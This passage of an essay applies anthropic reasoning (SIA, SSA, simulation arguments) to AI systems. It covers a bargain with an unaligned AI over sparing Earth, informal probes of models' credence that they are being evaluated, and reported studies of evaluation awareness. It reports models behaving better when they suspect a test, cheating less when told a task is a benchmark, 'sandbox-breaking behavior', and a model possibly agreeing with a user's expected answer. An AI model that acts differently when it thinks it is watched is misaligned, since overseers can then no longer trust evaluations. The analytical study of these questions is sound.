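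By sparing the Earth, the AI might still lose more than a planet. If it can't turn the Earth into a factory, it may start expanding later, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay loses at most one part in a hundred million of the resources within reach. He thinks people could agree to set aside one part in ten million for such rewards. Suppose that is the total for all the copies, and both civilisations can reach the same amount of resources. Under SIA, the AI compares q times the total reward with the loss from the delay, however many copies share the reward. If the delay loses one part in a hundred million, the offer is good enough only if q is above about 0.1. With q at 0.01, the offer is too small by a factor of ten.

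The earlier suggestion that humans should focus on the unsimulated case relies on the same reasoning. Matolcsi isn't convinced, because the simulators' universe could be so much larger than ours that even a tiny share of it would be worth more than everything we can see. He still tentatively concludes that the possibility of being simulated shouldn't change what people do, because they have no clear idea what their simulators would reward beyond ordinary decency.

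In Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, the agent asks which decision would give the best results if all its copies made it, using only its preferences and the prior probabilities of the possible worlds. Suppose someone offers Sleeping Beauty a ticket at each waking that costs x and pays 1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about her total winnings, she gains 2 × (1 − x) on tails and loses x on heads, so she should buy if x is below 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, she gains 1 − x on tails, so she should buy if x is below 1/2. These are the same price limits she would have if her credence in heads were 1/3 or 1/2, respectively, but the theory doesn't require her to adopt either credence.

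The substation AI can treat Matolcsi's offer in the same way. If q is 0.01 and 100 simulated copies get 10 planets each, sparing humanity gains 0.01 × 100 × 10 = 10 planets on average and loses one. An AI that cares about the total number of planets should accept. If it cares about the average per copy, it should refuse, because the expected gain is only about 0.1 planets and the expected loss is 0.99. The first AI acts like one using SIA and the second like one using narrow SSA, although neither has a credence about whether it is simulated.

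The total is the natural choice for an AI that wants paperclips wherever they are. It is harder to say what an AI that cares only about itself should do, because the theory has to settle whether such an AI also cares about its copies. The calculation still uses q and S, so an AI that has no idea how many copies a distant simulator runs may not know how to act either.

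## What current language models say about their own situation

People ask language models about Sleeping Beauty and about whether the current conversation is a test. The answers are sometimes consistent with SIA or even mention it, but it is hard to tell whether any model applies the rule to itself.

In early 2026, someone informally asked seven models for their "personal answers" to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem, with a percentage confidence in each. Newcomb's problem is about which boxes to take when a reliable predictor has already guessed your choice. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Google's Gemini 3 and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5). All seven gave 1/3 as Beauty's credence in heads, which is known as the "thirder" answer.

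The tester called this an exploration and said a rigorous version would ask each model thousands of times. The word "personal" may have influenced the answers, and on a second try Qwen declined to give a personal answer. Two of the models ran in the tester's own accounts, which may have stored preferences, though anonymous sessions later gave about the same results. The confidence figures also varied between responses. ChatGPT was more confident about Newcomb's problem in one and about Sleeping Beauty in another.

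The answers fit SIA, which gives 1/3, and the tester concluded that current models are aligned with SIA. But other approaches also give 1/3 or come close to it, such as Elga's argument or SSA with a wide enough reference class. The models may also be repeating the most common answer in their training data, which is one of the explanations the tester suggested. Claude sometimes abandoned its answer and became a double halfer, with 55% confidence, after the tester showed it a series of posts defending that view and talked it through the reasoning.

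A more informative test would use less famous cases, such as the coin example with translation AIs, townspeople or traffic AIs added, where SIA's answer stays the same but wide SSA's changes. A model couldn't answer all of these cases by recalling a well-known result. The questions would also have to be about the model's own copies, because a model could answer 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty without applying the same reasoning to itself.

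### A conversation about being evaluated

In the spring of 2026, the blogger sphelps asked Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for its credence that their conversation was part of an evaluation rather than ordinary use (*Can Anthropic’s Models Reason Anthropically*).

The model started with a prior of 5–10% that it was in an evaluation, because most people use Claude Code to write software. It raised the estimate because the question sounded like a researcher's test and came without a programming task. It then lowered the estimate to about 35% because the computer held believable traces of real work, such as notes about a laptop's sleep problem, which would be hard to fake. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning and seems sensible. To get from 5–10% to 35%, the evidence as a whole has to be about five to ten times as likely in an evaluation as in ordinary use.

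The second prompt introduced SIA. It claimed that evaluators run prompts like this thousands of times while ordinary users send them roughly once, and it asked what credence "naive SIA" would give. It also asked how the model's first answer would change in three other situations.

| Situation or method | Credence in an evaluation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.35 | 0.54 to 1 |
| The user has an Anthropic email address | 0.65 | 1.9 to 1 |
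| There are no memory files | 0.55 | 1.2 to 1 |
| The user spends 20 turns fixing a test first | 0.10 | 0.11 to 1 |
| "Naive SIA" | 0.999 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Final answer | 0.45 | 0.82 to 1 |

For the naive figure, the model guessed that evaluators send such prompts 1,000 to 100,000 times a year and ordinary users 10 to 100 times, a ratio it put at about 1,000 to 1. It then rejected this reference class as too broad, because evaluators rarely build a context with months of consistent personal history. When it counted only prompts with such a context, it got 0.45 to 0.55. It endorsed 0.45 and said it had been underconfident at 0.35.

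The 0.999 is a frequency among similar prompts in a single world, where SSA and SIA agree, so it isn't really SIA's answer. The model used one ratio, although its guesses allow any ratio from 10 to 1 to 10,000 to 1. It could have compared several worlds, such as three equally likely ones with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 evaluation prompts and 100 ordinary prompts each. If it had treated every prompt as reaching a copy, SIA would have given odds of 370 to 1, or about 0.997, and narrow SSA about 0.97. The rules nearly agree here because evaluations are common in all three worlds.

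The model was right to narrow the group, but SIA doesn't use a reference class. Most of the prompts in the first count would have come with different files and a different email address, so the instances that received them weren't copies of this one. Unlike the number on your hand in Carlsmith's white room, the personal files aren't equally likely in both settings, so the model should have taken them into account from the start. Strictly, the relevant number is how many evaluations reproduce this one user's session, and nobody can work that out from the number of similar prompts.

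The model's numbers are also inconsistent. To bring the odds down from 1,000 to 1 to 0.82 to 1, the personal context has to be about 1,200 times as likely in ordinary use as in an evaluation. But by the model's own estimate, removing the memory files would only raise its credence from 0.35 to 0.55, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.3. The email address and the rest of the setup might explain some of the gap, though hardly a factor of 500. The model's consistency check subtracted 0.20 for the memory files from 0.55 to get 0.35, but this couldn't fail because the 0.20 was just the difference between those two numbers.

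This was one session of self-report, and the user's prompts shaped it heavily. The user brought up SIA, suggested that it would favour an evaluation by orders of magnitude, and invited the model to admit that it had been overconfident or underconfident. The blogger thinks the model found a flaw in its reasoning and corrected it. The model may instead have been agreeing with a user who seemed to expect a higher number. sphelps warns about this tendency when discussing models' reports about being conscious.

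The blogger points out an advantage of asking a model whether it is being evaluated: people can check the answers over many trials. If the model is well calibrated, about 45% of the conversations in which it answers 0.45 will be evaluations. A single conversation can't show whether a model is calibrated, and in this one the right answer is unclear, because a blogger probing a model for an article is somewhere between a test and ordinary use.

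In a separate conversation, the same model used SSA, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. It wrote that its running in the first decade of capable language models was mild evidence that few more such systems would run, or that growth in computing would slow sooner than people expect, though it called the argument suspect. This is the doomsday argument applied to an early AI, and SIA cancels it. "Mild" is an odd description, since the same argument shifted the odds by a factor of 10,000 in the earlier example. The model seems to draw on the literature, but there is no sign that it consistently uses one rule.

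### Being tested and being simulated

Opus 4.7's 0.45 was its credence that someone was evaluating it, not that it was a simulated copy. A laboratory could evaluate the substation AI without simulating it, by sending it a trick instruction and watching what it does with real breakers. A later civilisation could also simulate an AI to reconstruct its own past, without testing the AI. The evidence Opus 4.7 cited, such as the style of the question, bears on whether it was being evaluated and hardly at all on whether it was simulated.

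Models sometimes raise the possibility that they are in a test rather than deployed. In May 2026, sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world since their training ended, draw conclusions from it, and name the one they would most want to verify (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). GPT-5.5 chose the claim that it was really deployed and not in a "prompt fiction or test harness". On Anthropic's website, Opus 4.7 chose whether the world it was reasoning about was the actual one or a test or replay with a made-up date. In Claude Code, the same model chose the version number of the Linux kernel.

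The prompt is more or less a request for this sort of doubt, and the difference between the two Opus answers suggests that the surrounding text strongly affects the answer. GPT-5.5 also called it highly likely that it was one of many short-lived instances, but it didn't use this to estimate its chance of being in a test. Opus 4.7 suggested checking a current news headline or a timestamp from an unforgeable source. A headline could expose a carelessly built test, but a simulator can write headlines, just as it can falsify the hardware register.

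### How often models notice a test

Developers measure evaluation awareness, the narrower matter of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Some of the newest figures are for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards in Fable.

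Anthropic published figures on how often a model's belief that it is being tested is connected to a specific choice it makes. They appear in a system card, a report on how Anthropic tested the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence shows such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

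cheema objects that the card leaves the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear and hardly estimates how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The scoring makes this worse, because it combines noticing a test with acting on it. A model that was certain it was in a test but did nothing differently would get a low score. So the 43% isn't the share of tests that the model noticed, and it isn't a credence either.

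Other measurements count how often models mention a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic reported that the earlier Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

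*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, by Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI (2026), compares six models in a safety test with the same models in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

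If one conversation in ten is a test, the top of the range Opus 4.7 gave as its prior, then the share of conversations mentioning evaluation that really are tests would run from about 21% with the least favourable combination of those rates to about 67% with the most favourable. Even a model that notices most tests can therefore be wrong most of the time when it suspects one, because real use is much more common.

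The models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the tests than in real use, although the tests and real cases were only approximately matched. Hsu and Arnesen also found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed them substantially. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions.

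An outside test of Fable 5.2 seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the change that had been most informative in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line also gives a clue to what the test measures.

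A model's ability to recognise tests also affects how many copies it has, because an instance that sees an obvious mistake in a test isn't a copy of any deployed instance. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that more capable models spot artificial environments more easily, so laboratories will find it harder to make copies of deployed models. We can infer little from this about a distant superintelligence, which could presumably make fewer such mistakes.

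Laboratories can get closer to exact copies by replaying real conversations, as in the substation example. But Infobae reports that OpenAI warned a model may still notice inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses.

Opus 4.7 told the blogger that it could hardly distinguish a curious researcher from a structured test, and that this was a reason to behave the same way with both. sphelps finds this more reassuring than a promise never to deceive anyone. But the reason no longer applies once a model can tell the difference, and Fable 5.2's cheating rate may be an example. In guidance that cheema quotes, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and calls it "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". An AI that followed this advice in the substation would treat the breakers as real whether its credence that they were simulated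 was 0.495 or 0.98.
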